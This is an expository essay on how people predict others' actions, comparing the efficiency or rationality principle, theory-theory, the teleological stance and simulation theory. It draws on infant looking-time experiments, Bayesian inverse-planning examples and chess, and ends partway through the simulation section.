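# How people predict what others will do: the rationality principle, mental simulation, and what a trained predictor would learn

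## What an account of action prediction has to explain

Action prediction is the everyday ability to work out what another person is about to do. It overlaps with what philosophers and psychologists call mindreading, folk psychology or theory of mind, the ability to represent and reason about other people's mental states, though they dispute whether predicting an action always requires this. People predict actions constantly and mostly without noticing, so it isn't obvious how they do it. One answer is that they work out what someone wants and expect that person to pursue it in the most efficient way. A rival answer is that they apply their own decision-making to the other person's situation, without acting on the result, and expect the other person to act on the same decision. In principle, a machine-learning system trained to predict human behaviour could learn to use either method.

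Suppose a friend is making coffee. She has spooned the grounds into the machine and is holding its empty water tank, but the water company has shut off the supply. A bottle of mineral water stands on the counter. Nearly anyone watching would expect her to reach for the bottle.

The developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) use a version of this case in *'Obsessed with goals'*. The prediction is easy, even though the observer may never have seen anyone fill a coffee machine from a bottle. He has only the goal (coffee), the state of the kitchen, some general knowledge of machines and bottles, and perhaps some acquaintance with this friend's habits. He can use these to predict that there will soon be a cup of coffee. He can also predict the steps in between by dividing the task into sub-goals, such as getting water into the tank, and dividing those into movements as small as a grasp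 or a step. These finer predictions let him find out that he was wrong. If she reaches for the tea bags, he will revise the goal to tea, or suspect that she is mistaken about what is in the box.

### Two directions of inference

Csibra and Gergely distinguish two kinds of inference. In goal-to-action inference, an observer who already knows that someone wants coffee predicts that she will fetch water. In action-to-goal inference, the observer sees her spooning grounds into a filter and concludes that she wants coffee. In practice people go back and forth between the two, but the computations differ, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other.

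Both are inverse problems, meaning the available information doesn't determine the answer. Vision is the standard example. Infinitely many arrangements of objects would cast the same flat image on the retina, yet the visual system settles on one.

Inferring an action from a goal raises the same problem. The friend could get her coffee by designing a new machine, or by planting a coffee bush in the garden and waiting. No observer takes these options seriously, but the goal alone doesn't rule them out, so the observer's method of prediction must do so.

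To go the other way, from action to goal, suppose she pours water from a bottle into a cup. She may want a drink, or she may want to empty the bottle, cool the cup, or measure how much water is left, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Csibra and Gergely think that inferring goals from actions is hard mainly for humans. An animal that cares about only a few rewards, such as food or shelter, need only check whether an action brought one of them. People pursue goals of practically any kind and ascribe them to one another just as freely.

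The problem is harder if the observer also wants to know the beliefs behind the action. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, imagine a stranger who walks up to a restaurant table and starts talking in a foreign language. He may have a question and believe that the diners speak only that language. He may want to impress them and believe that speaking it will impress them, or want to make them laugh and believe that it's funny. All three pairings of a belief with a desire lead to the same behaviour.

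Solving an inverse problem requires an extra assumption. For instance, when a scene doesn't show where the light is coming from, human vision assumes it comes from above and interprets shading as bumps or hollows on that basis. This assumption is usually right because daylight comes from above, but it gives the wrong answer under artificial lighting from below. An account of action prediction therefore has to identify the assumption that people make about one another and explain where it would mislead them.

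### Three candidate assumptions

The simplest account is that the observer expects her to do what people have done before. On this view, the observer stores links between actions and their effects (psychologists call these action-effect associations), so that seeing the action brings the effect to mind and thinking of the effect brings the action to mind. Infants seem to learn something similar. Amanda Woodward found in 1998 that six-month-olds who had watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects expected it to go for the same object after the two had changed places. This kind of recall is fast, but in the kitchen it gives the wrong answer, because the action most strongly linked to filling a coffee machine is turning on the tap. Links also don't help an observer choose among effects. Running makes people sweat and gets them to the bus stop, and someone who has seen both results many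 times still has to decide which one the runner is after.

A second candidate is the principle that an agent will take the most efficient action available towards its goal, given the constraints of the situation. This is the rationality principle, also called the "efficiency principle" or the "principle of rational action". An observer who knows that the goal is to get water into the machine can work out which available action would take the least effort, and so predict that the agent will use the bottle, even without having seen anyone do it. An observer who knows only the action can look for an end state that it would be an efficient way of reaching. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that inefficiency then counts as evidence against a goal. They add that people all over the world also watch dance and ritual, which is a difficulty for the principle because most dancing is an inefficient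 way of getting anywhere. Observers also need to know the relevant facts. If they don't know that the bottle is empty, they will apply the principle correctly and still predict the wrong action.

Or he may assume that she will do what he would do. He imagines having her goal, uses his own decision-making to work out what to do, and attributes the result to her. (Simulation theorists call a decision process "offline" when it runs on pretend inputs like this and the person doesn't act on the output.) He arrives at the bottle this way too. To infer a goal from an action, he tries out desires in imagination until he finds one that would make him do what he sees her do. He narrows the options by assuming that the other person has roughly his own body, knowledge and preferences. This is mostly true of human beings but plainly false of many non-human agents, and the method doesn't help him when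 he couldn't perform the action himself or has never done anything like it.

So the dry tap example is evidence against association, but it doesn't help us choose between efficiency and simulation. Csibra and Gergely concede that when one person predicts another, reasoning from efficiency "can hardly be discriminated from simulation procedures", because the observer also normally takes the efficient option.

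### The rationality principle and its relatives

The rationality principle belongs to a group of views on which observers use general knowledge about agents to predict what they will do. These views differ a good deal in how much the observer has to know.

Theory-theory requires the predictor to know the most, since it says that people predict others by applying a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds produce behaviour. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares this with grammar: a speaker can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and theory-theorists think everyday psychology also rests on hidden rules. These rules connect mental states with what a person perceives, with each other and with action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives two examples, both of which hold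 only if other things are equal. If someone stands in front of an object and turns her eyes to it, with working sight and good conditions, she will see it. If she wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, she will decide on that action. Some theory-theorists think children work out such rules from evidence, much as a scientist would, while others think a large part is innate.

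The philosopher Daniel Dennett replaces the list of laws with a single idealisation, which he calls the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, the observer assumes that people believe the truths that are relevant to their interests and within their experience, and that they have ordinary desires for food, comfort and survival. The observer also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Dennett distinguishes this strategy from predicting by physics and from predicting by design, which lets anyone tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. He applies the intentional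 stance to chess computers and clams as well as people. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that the strategy predicts, "whatever its innards", as an intentional system.

The teleological stance, which Csibra and Gergely ascribe to infants, is simpler still, because it leaves out beliefs and desires. An observer who takes it uses the rationality principle to relate the action, the goal state and the physical constraints to one another. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the difference with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's state of mind. They propose that infants begin with explanations that refer only to the world. In a later chapter,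 *Teleological understanding of actions*, they suggest that even adults normally interpret actions without referring to mental states, and bring them in only when they have reason to think that someone is wrong about the world.

This would matter in the coffee case if the friend hadn't heard that the water was off. An observer who considered only the actual state of the kitchen would expect her to reach for the bottle, while one who took the intentional stance would consider what is efficient given her beliefs and expect her to try the tap. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) argue that both stances use the same principle, and that children first apply it to the facts and only later to what someone believes the facts to be. In their 1998 paper, they draw an analogy with imaginary numbers, which mathematicians added so that every real number would have a square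 root. Nobody has to write 7 as a complex number with an imaginary part of zero, and similarly an observer who can reason about beliefs doesn't need to consider them when they match the facts.

On all of these views, the observer applies a general claim about agents, whether a set of psychological laws or just a rule of efficiency. Simulation theory says the observer doesn't need one, because he can use his own mind as a model of the other person's. Stich and Nichols compare the two approaches to the ways an engineer can predict how a new plane will behave: she can calculate from a textbook of aerodynamics or put a model in a wind tunnel.

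The grouping is rough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the intentional stance as a rival to simulation, separate from theory-theory, and places the infant research under it. A single principle of efficiency is also much less to store than a whole folk psychology, so the claim that a theory is too much to store is a much stronger objection to theory-theory than to the teleological stance.

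### How the debate arose

Modern defenders of the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place find it in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writings on sympathy. Around the middle of the twentieth century, R. G. Collingwood and others debated whether the study of history needs a method like this. But from the 1960s, most people in the field assumed that the ability to interpret others rests on an implicit theory.

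The current debate dates from 1986, when Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism" and Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation". Alvin Goldman's "Interpretation Psychologized" followed in 1989. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, recalls that one of the first motives was economy, since a brain that could use itself as a stand-in would not need to build a general model of systems like itself. Philosophers also cared because the debate bore on eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs or desires because the folk theory that posits them is false. Stich and Nichols point out that if ordinary people use no theory when they explain each other, there is no such theory to be false.

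The infant research began separately. In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues reported that one-year-olds expect a moving shape to stop detouring once nothing blocks its way. The paper's title, "Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age", borrows Dennett's term. Three years later Csibra and Gergely cautiously proposed that infants form this expectation without attributing mental states to the shape. Partly because the two accounts had separate origins, they developed around different evidence. Simulation theorists and theory-theorists debated how children come to understand false beliefs, while researchers studying efficiency measured how long infants looked at animations of moving circles.

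### What an observer computes, and how

Much of the later argument depends on a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 between the task a system performs, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two people can both get 391 for 17 times 23, one by long multiplication and the other by subtracting 69 (3 times 23) from 460 (20 times 23), so their answers alone don't show which procedure each person used.

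The claim that people expect others to act efficiently is about which predictions people make in which situations, not how they make them. Someone can accept it and still hold either that people predict this way by applying a rule of efficiency or that they do so by running their own decision-making offline.

The two questions are easy to confuse. In the last step of Dennett's recipe, the observer does "a little practical reasoning" from the beliefs and desires he has ascribed. The recipe doesn't specify whether he consults a theory of what rational agents decide or simply reasons as he would about his own affairs, as simulation theorists think he does.

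Something similar has happened with inverse planning, a method for inferring goals by asking which goal would make a roughly efficient planner likely to take the observed action. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed it, describe the observer as working backwards through a causal theory of rational action. Gordon objects that the observer could just as well work backwards through his own planning system, without a theory of planning. He quotes Baker and colleagues describing this possibility and says they accept that it would explain their data equally well.

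A good fit between such a model and people's judgements is therefore evidence about what people compute, but only cases where the procedures give different results can provide evidence about how they compute it. For example, someone's choices may be inefficient in a regular way that he isn't aware of. If he predicts other people's choices by simulation, he should expect the same inefficiency from them, but if he applies the rationality principle, he should expect them to choose more efficiently than he does.

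## Predicting from the goal and an assumption of efficiency

If people predict others by assuming efficiency, they should be able to predict unfamiliar kinds of agents and actions they have never seen anyone perform. Infants are a good test because they have been watching people for a year or less and can't have learned much folk psychology from conversation. Most of the evidence in this section comes from studies of infants, in which the agents are often circles on a screen.

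Csibra and Gergely stated the principle in 1998 as a condition on explanations. A goal state explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" among those that reality allows. Later versions replace "justifiable" with "efficient" or "rational".

An observer who can't see a behaviour as an efficient way of reaching some end shouldn't ascribe that end as a goal, and so has no goal to base a prediction on. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, illustrates this with a bottle of wine. Pulling the cork is a means of getting at the wine, but nobody would expect a host to do it if the bottle were empty or every glass were already full. So the observer has to consider the surroundings as well as the movement and its result.

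### The jumping circle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) asked whether one-year-olds predict behaviour from a goal and an assumption of efficiency. They thought earlier evidence was inconclusive, because simpler processes could explain how infants tell agents from other objects and why they gesture to get things they want. An infant who sees a behaviour as aimed at a goal should expect the agent to switch to whatever action is most efficient when the situation changes.

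The experimenters used a method called habituation. An infant watches the same short film repeatedly until she looks at it much less than she did at first. She is then shown something different, and the experimenters time how long she looks, on the assumption that infants look longer at what they didn't expect. The first film showed a small circle and a large circle with a rectangle between them. The small circle approached, jumped over the rectangle and touched the large one. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two test films in random order. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight across.

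The twelve-month-olds looked significantly longer at the jump than at the straight path. Their looking time for the straight path did not rise above the low level it had reached by the end of habituation. If they had only learned how the circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them, because they had never seen it.

To check whether infants just enjoy watching jumps or find it odd when something jumps over nothing, the experimenters habituated other infants to the same jump with the rectangle *behind* the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants then saw the same two test films as in the main experiment and looked at both for equally long, as the principle predicts. The jump had never been an efficient way to reach the large circle, so the infants had no grounds for attributing a goal to the small circle and no particular expectation about how it would approach next.

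In 1999 the same group found this pattern at nine months but not at six. Csibra plots the looking times from both studies, and the difference between the two test films was significant at the 5% level or better at nine and twelve months.

An infant's longer look at the jump shows that it fitted her expectations worse than the straight path did. It doesn't show whether she had worked out the straight path before the circle moved, or what produced her expectations. In *What should a robot learn from an infant*, a talk to roboticists, Gergely recalls arguing with AI researchers who claimed that neural-network simulations could reproduce the results without any notion of a goal or of efficiency.

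Infants also show this effect when they watch a hand instead of shapes. Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville showed twelve-month-olds two transparent boxes, each with a different toy inside. A hand touched one box, opened it and took the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the other box, which now held the toy it had taken earlier. In a control condition, the hand made the same movements, but the toys sat in front of the boxes during habituation, so opening a box did not help the hand reach a toy. These infants formed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch after the swap.

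Infants are also less likely to copy an odd action when the circumstances explain it. Andrew Meltzoff found that most fourteen-month-olds who watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with his forehead did the same a week later. Gergely and colleagues repeated this in 2002 with an adult who was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, and only a minority of infants used their heads. On the efficiency reading, infants took the blanket to be the reason she hadn't used her hands, and because their own hands were free, they had no reason to copy her.

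The original finding then becomes the puzzling one, because infants copy someone who needlessly presses a light with her head, even though they could easily use their hands. *Beyond rational imitation*, whose abstract appears in Central European University's list *Publications of Gergely, Gy*, proposes that infants treat the action as a lesson in how people do things. In its experiments, fourteen-month-olds copied an arbitrary action only when the adult had performed it communicatively, as if showing it to them. If that's right, infants assume efficiency when they interpret ordinary actions, but suspend that assumption when someone seems to be teaching.

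### Agents without agency cues, and goals out of sight

Many psychologists in the 1990s believed that infants first identify agents by a visible sign and only then reason about their goals. David Premack had proposed in 1990 that this sign was self-propulsion, and that infants treat anything that seems to start moving by itself as intentional. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) tested this by removing the cues. Nine- and twelve-month-olds saw how the small circle got to the large circle, but did not see it start moving by itself or show any other sign of life. The infants still formed the same expectation as before. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that they had seen one object behave like an agent and assumed that another was one too.

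Csibra and colleagues argued that naive psychology applies from the start to anything whose behaviour satisfies the efficiency principle, rather than beginning as a set of beliefs about people or animals. Later work softened this claim a little. According to Csibra, twelve-month-olds more readily ascribe goals to shapes that move by themselves than to shapes that another object has knocked into motion, so self-propulsion helps, though infants don't need it. He suggests that they also notice when a thing adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances, a cue that comes from the efficiency principle itself.

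Dogs may not assume efficiency. In an experiment listed by CEU, dogs chose an object that avoided obstacles over one that kept bumping into them. When both objects avoided obstacles but only one took an efficient route to its target, toddlers preferred the efficient one and dogs showed no preference.

The estimated age at which infants begin to expect efficiency has fallen since 1999. By 2013 Csibra and Gergely were putting it at six months or earlier. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes a study in which infants of six to eight months watched an agent reach for an object with something else in the way. They looked longer when the agent moved objects unnecessarily than when its arm bent around the obstacle in a way no real arm could, which suggests that wasted effort surprised them more than a physically impossible movement.

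So far the infants could see both the goal and the constraints and had only to judge the action. But the principle links goal, constraints and action, so anyone who knows two of them should be able to infer the third. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, hid the goal in one experiment and the constraint in another.

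To hide the goal, the experimenters showed infants a chase but not a catch. A small ball passed through a narrow gap between two barriers and left the screen. A bigger ball, which couldn't fit through the gap, followed by going around the barriers and left in the same direction. For one group, the experimenters then widened the gap. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the big ball made its old detour than when it followed the small ball through. For another group, the experimenters revealed the area where the balls had gone, so that the infants could see the small ball stop. These infants looked longer when the big ball changed course and passed the small ball than when it stopped beside it.

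That last result has a weakness, since a ball rolling past another may be more interesting to watch. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner and Carey, 2005) therefore describes a version that controlled for the total amount of motion in the two endings. The study also added a condition that didn't begin with a chase, to detect any preference for one ending regardless of the beginning. The original finding held up with these controls.

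In the experiment with a hidden constraint, a ball jumped on its way to another ball, as in 1995, but a screen covered the space beneath the jump. The experimenters then removed the screen to show either an obstacle or nothing. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when there was nothing. The jump was physically possible without an obstacle, and the infants had never seen one there, so their only reason to expect one was that it would have made the jump worth the effort.

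Nine-month-olds failed both tasks, although infants of that age pass the original one. Infants seem able to judge an action against a goal and an obstacle they can see before they can infer one that is missing.

### Is it rationality or just motor competence?

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the 1995 data but rejected the interpretation. On their view, infants don't judge whether the small circle is rational. They ascribe a goal to it from perceptible features: it keeps heading in one direction, there is a target in that direction, and it moves more often or more forcefully than usual. They also expect anything with a goal to have a certain motor competence. For example, they expect that a pursuer won't turn left if its target moves right, and that if a barrier disappears, the pursuer will stop doing what the barrier had made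 necessary. An infant with these expectations would look longer at the pointless jump even without any idea of rationality.

Premack and Premack also think the 1995 paper credited infants with far too much. Following Dennett, Gergely and colleagues had taken the result to show that infants adopt the intentional stance, which involves ascribing beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack call this gratuitous, because a pursuer that follows its target to the left is responding to what it perceives, and ascribing to it a belief that turning left will lead to contact adds nothing. They mention patients with damage to the parietal cortex who can't imagine certain movements but can still carry them out.

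Their other complaint is that if an object has to be rational before anyone can ascribe intentions to it, then nobody can see an agent as pursuing a goal irrationally, which people obviously do. Their examples are a ball that jumps higher than the barrier requires or turns somersaults on the way over, and a little man who walks to his destination backwards or cleans his glasses as he goes. They ask whether an infant would deny that these agents have goals, and say no theory predicts where infants would draw the line.

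Gergely and Csibra argued in a reply the same year that the Premacks' idea of an "appropriate" change of action restates the principle of rational action less precisely. They seem to be right. When the barrier disappears, the small circle could reach the large circle by going straight, by continuing to jump, or by going in a wide arc around where the barrier stood. The Premacks need a standard that makes only one of these appropriate, and the standard that matches the infants' looking times is taking the most efficient path.

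The Premacks made a stronger case about beliefs. In their reply, Gergely and Csibra call the teleological stance "as yet nonmentalistic", a weaker claim than the word "intentional" in the title of the 1995 paper suggested.

Psychologists have since tested whether infants attribute goals to agents that act inefficiently. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* includes an experiment in which an agent goes around a wall to reach an object but takes a much wider detour than the wall requires. If infants ascribe a goal whenever an agent picks one object over another, the extra distance shouldn't matter. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* concludes from several studies, some of which tracked where infants looked in anticipation, that inefficient action may prevent infants of seven to twelve months from seeing an action as goal-directed. So infants may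 expect about as much efficiency from agents as the principle requires.

Any adult can see that a man who cleans his glasses on the way to the bus stop is still going to the bus stop. The objection therefore has some force against the principle as a description of adults, at least when the principle allows only the single most efficient action. The probabilistic version described below fixes this.

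### When the agent is wrong about the world

The infants in these experiments could judge every action against the facts, because nobody in the films was mistaken. But in Csibra and Gergely's account, an observer makes sense of the friend who hasn't heard that the water is off by adding "fictional" states of affairs to the explanation. These are states that don't match what the observer himself takes to be real. He attributes them to the agent and treats them as existing before she acts, so the imagined goal becomes her desire and the imagined constraints become her beliefs.

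The observer then expects the person to act efficiently in the imagined kitchen, where the tap works and is easier to use than the bottle. Pretence works the same way. A child who holds a banana to her ear is acting efficiently in an imagined world where the banana is a telephone.

Csibra and Gergely argue that a second advantage of reasoning about beliefs and desires is that it gives people more ways to influence others. Someone who can reason only about goals and physical constraints has to change the constraints to change what another person will do, for instance by standing in her way. Reasoning about beliefs and desires makes it possible to inform, promise and plead as well.

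This account assumes that infants reason teleologically before they can reason about beliefs. But infants might already have a theory of mind and consider only the facts to save effort, since most beliefs are true. Csibra and Gergely admitted in 1998 that their infant data couldn't rule this out, but they proposed testing it with children with autism, who often fail tasks that require them to ascribe mental states. If teleological reasoning is only an abbreviated theory of mind, these children should also fail the jumping-circle task. Csibra cites later studies in which people with autism ascribed goals to animated shapes just as typical children did. This supports the view that the two abilities are separate, but it doesn't show which one infants use.

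Infants may also take beliefs into account earlier than Csibra and Gergely supposed in their 1998 paper, which dated the earliest evidence of mentalistic interpretation to the age of two or three. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched rabbits open boxes, one of which held a desired toy. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants spent 58% of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the right box. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in its original box, infants spent 57% on the rabbit that opened that box. Both figures are reliably above the 50% expected by chance. But the effects are modest, and a preference for one rabbit over another isn't a prediction of what either will do.

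The philosopher Johannes Roessler and the psychologist Josef Perner defend a different version of teleology, in which the observer cites objective reasons for acting. For someone making coffee, the dry tap and the bottle on the counter are a reason to reach for the bottle, whether or not she is aware of them. The observer looks at the kitchen, sees what there is reason to do, and expects her to do it. If she wrongly thinks the tap works, he can suppose that it does and see that there would then be reason to turn it on. He is still thinking about taps and bottles, only hypothetically, and doesn't have to think of her belief as an inner cause of her action.

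The two versions lead to the same result for many predictions, but efficiency only concerns how to reach a goal, while reasons can also bear on whether the goal is worth reaching. An observer who thinks in terms of reasons can predict, before the friend has done anything, that she will make coffee, because she has guests and it is four o'clock. An observer who relies on efficiency needs some other way to identify her goal.

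### From a rule to a probability

As a rule, the principle selects one action and excludes the others. Inverse planning, the method that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed, gives every available action a probability instead, which is higher the less the action costs:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(−β × cost)

The cost is whatever the agent wants to keep low, such as distance, time or effort. The number β (beta) represents how reliably the agent chooses the lower-cost option. The observer computes the exponential for each available action, then divides each result by their sum to get that action's probability.

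Suppose the barrier is gone and the agent has only two options, a straight path to the large circle that costs 4 and a jump that costs 6. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 0.0183 for the straight path and 0.0025 for the jump, so the probability of the straight path is 0.0183 / 0.0208, or 0.88. With β = 0.5, it is 0.73. At β = 0, the agent ignores cost and the two options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the straight path approaches 1, so the strict principle is the limiting case of the formula.

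The costs affect the probabilities only through their difference, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Doubling the costs and halving β also changes nothing, so a value of β means little unless we know how the costs are measured.

The Premacks' awkward cases are no longer a problem. Suppose the barrier is in place, an ordinary jump has a cost of 6, and a slightly higher one has a cost of 6.5. With β = 1, the higher jump is about 0.6 times as likely as the ordinary one, so an observer has little reason to doubt the goal. A jump with somersaults that has a cost of 10 is only about 0.02 times as likely as the ordinary one, and the observer might well suspect that the ball has a different goal.

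To infer a goal from an action, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) is proportional to P(action | goal) × P(goal)

He asks how likely the action would be under each goal and weights the answer by how likely he thought the goal was beforehand.

Suppose there is no barrier, but a star hangs in the air between the two circles. The observer thinks the small circle is equally likely to want only to touch the large circle or to collect the star on the way there. If it wants only to touch the large circle, the straight path takes 4 units of effort and the jump takes 6, as before. If it wants the star, jumping through it takes 6, while going along the ground and climbing up to it from below takes 9. With β = 1, the probability of a jump is 0.95 if it wants the star and 0.12 if it doesn't. If the observer sees it jump, the probability that it wants the star is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or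 0.89. The table gives the results for other values of β.

| β | Probability of the straight path, if the goal is only to touch the large circle | Probability that the goal includes the star, after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The more efficient the observer takes the agent to be, the more he can learn from a single movement. At β = 0 he learns nothing, because an agent that ignores effort is equally likely to jump whatever its goal. We can also quantify Schachner and Carey's point that inefficiency is evidence against a goal. At β = 1, one unnecessary jump lowers the probability that the circle only wants to touch the other one from 0.5 to 0.11.

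The observer's prior belief also matters. If he thinks only one circle in ten has the star as its goal, the same jump raises the probability of that goal to only 0.47, and he should wait for another jump before deciding.

The same arithmetic applies to the hidden obstacle in the 2003 experiment. Suppose that with a barrier behind the screen, the ball could jump at a cost of 6 or go around at a cost of 9, and that without a barrier it could also go straight at a cost of 4. These are the costs from the star example, so an observer who started out thinking a barrier was as likely as not should be 89% sure of one after seeing the ball jump. An infant with an expectation even roughly like this would be surprised to find the space behind the screen empty.

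To extend the method to mistaken agents, the observer works out how efficient each action would be if the agent's beliefs were true. If the friend reaches for the dry tap, she may want coffee and think the tap works, or she may know it has been dry and want to find out whether the water is back on. As with the stranger in the restaurant, the observer has to weigh combinations of belief and desire. Baker and colleagues published a model in 2017 that infers beliefs and desires jointly in this way.

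Models of this sort can be tested much more precisely than the verbal principle. Csibra and Gergely cited early work by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe as showing that the efficiency assumption can be implemented computationally. In their 2009 paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared inverse planning with people's judgements of an agent's goals and found a good fit. The fit is most informative where a simpler rule would give different answers, such as picking whichever goal the agent is currently heading towards. That rule works well in open space, but it would fail as soon as the big ball in the chase turned aside to go around the barriers. An inverse planner would still identify the small ball as the big ball's target because it takes the barriers into account.

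Gordon's objection applies to the formula too, since observers could be using their own planning to generate the probabilities. The formula also treats departures from efficiency as noise around the best option, even when they follow a regular pattern.

### Rewards as well as costs

So far the goal has been fixed and only the costs have varied, but people also decide whether a goal is worth pursuing. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that observers assume agents maximise utility, which is the reward of an outcome minus the cost of getting it. They call this the naive utility calculus, using "naive" to mean part of everyday thinking. In the formula, "reward minus cost" replaces "minus cost".

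This lets an observer infer what someone values from how much effort she will make to get it. Suppose a woman can get a pear with 2 units of effort or climb a tree for an apple with 6. If she valued the two equally, then at β = 1 she would choose the apple only about 2% of the time. If the apple were worth 6 units more to her than the pear, she would choose it 88% of the time. An observer who sees her climb should therefore conclude that she much prefers apples. If the apple had been easier to get than the pear, he should conclude very little from seeing her take it, because she would probably have taken it even if she had no preference.

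Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds already infer how much an agent values a goal from how much effort it will make to reach it. Infants must be tracking more than whether the agent takes the shortest available path, because that alone wouldn't let them compare two goals the agent had approached efficiently.

*Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* extends the idea to pairs. Infants watched one shape push a ball through a gap in a wall and a second shape pick it up and take it to its destination. The infants expected the two shapes to keep their combined effort low. This prediction can differ from one made by considering each agent alone, because a little more effort from one may save the other a lot.

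Adding rewards also makes the account too easy to defend, because an observer can find a reward that would make almost any behaviour efficient. The observer could say that a man who takes the long way home likes the view, or that a circle that jumps over nothing likes jumping. If the observer can adjust the agent's beliefs as well, he can rationalise practically any behaviour after it has happened. To test the account, the observer must therefore settle on the agent's rewards and beliefs in one situation and then predict what the agent will do in another. The 1995 experiment was a simple test of this kind, since the infants had to identify the circle's goal while the barrier was there, and the experimenters tested their expectations after it was gone.

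## Predicting by running one's own decision process

To predict his opponent's next move, a chess player has to work out which moves look good from her side of the board, and he has only his own chess thinking to do it with. The rationality principle is not enough, because it implies only that she will play the move that best serves her goal of winning, and in most positions neither player knows which move that is. According to simulation theory, people use their own thinking to predict one another in many situations besides chess.

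In a 1986 passage that Stich and Nichols quote, Robert Gordon says that chess players report picturing the board from the other side and taking the opponent's pieces for their own. They pretend that their reasons have shifted to match, and then "make up their mind what to do".

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the player has White and has left a pawn undefended as bait. If Black's queen takes the pawn, White can trap the queen. The player wants to know whether his opponent will take the pawn.

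Stich and Nichols, who reject simulation theory but describe it carefully, begin with how people make their own decisions. A person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which produces a decision, and other mechanisms turn the decision into movement. For a person to simulate someone else, the system has to accept beliefs and desires that the person doesn't have, and its output must not reach the mechanisms for movement.

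So the player first sets aside what his opponent doesn't share, his wish for White to win and his knowledge that the pawn is bait. He then adopts the desires and beliefs he thinks she has: she wants Black to win, she sees the same pieces, and she may think he plays carelessly. Next, he looks for a good move for Black, as he would if he were playing Black. Say he decides to take the pawn. He made this decision offline, so instead of moving the black queen, he attributes the decision to his opponent and expects her to take the pawn.

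People might simulate others' decisions without noticing, and without picturing anything. Gordon says he needs no imagery to simulate having a million dollars in the bank. People can also use the procedure on themselves. Someone who wonders what he would do about a burglar in the basement can run his decision process with the belief that there is one and see what he decides. The process doesn't have to end in a single decision. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that an observer in the other person's role may just find some actions attractive and others unattractive, so that any of several actions would not surprise him. This gives simulation theorists something like the graded expectations of inverse planning, but without numerical probabilities.

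The prediction is reliable only if the player's decision-making system works like his opponent's and the pretend inputs are close to her real ones. Either condition can fail on its own. If he can't put the trap out of his mind, he will expect her to see it too, which is an egocentric error. If she is a beginner, he may have all her beliefs and aims right and still predict a better move than she finds, because he is a stronger player.

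### Starting from oneself

In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon proposes that an observer starts from his own beliefs and desires and changes them only as needed. Suppose the observer sees someone walking toward a puddle. If he suspended all his own beliefs and desires, he would lose the belief that the puddle is there and the wish to stay dry, and he needs both to predict that the walker will step around it. But if he kept them all and added nothing, he could not allow for a walker who differs from him.

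The observer starts with the like-me assumption. Until something suggests otherwise, he treats the other person as perceiving, believing and wanting what he would in her place. Goldman extends this assumption to basic likings, such as those for food, love and warmth. Dennett argues that simulating something requires knowledge of it, so simulation becomes a form of theorizing. Simulation theorists reply that the observer only has to *be* similar to the other person and doesn't need a theory.

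Even when the situation is the same, a predictor may have to adjust for differences between himself and the other person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an acquaintance is about to vote, and the observer thinks candidate A is obviously the better choice. Then he remembers things she has said, or how she dresses and what she eats. He tries to imagine being someone with these habits, as an actor would, and in that role he may find himself choosing candidate B. But he seems to need some general knowledge about people to know that dress and diet have any bearing on a vote.

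### Working backwards from an action

Now suppose the opponent ignores the pawn and moves a rook to the edge of the board. To find out why, the player imagines being in her position with different aims. If he were playing Black and wanted to protect the king, he would have moved something else, but he would have made this move if he wanted to attack along the edge, so he attributes that aim to her.

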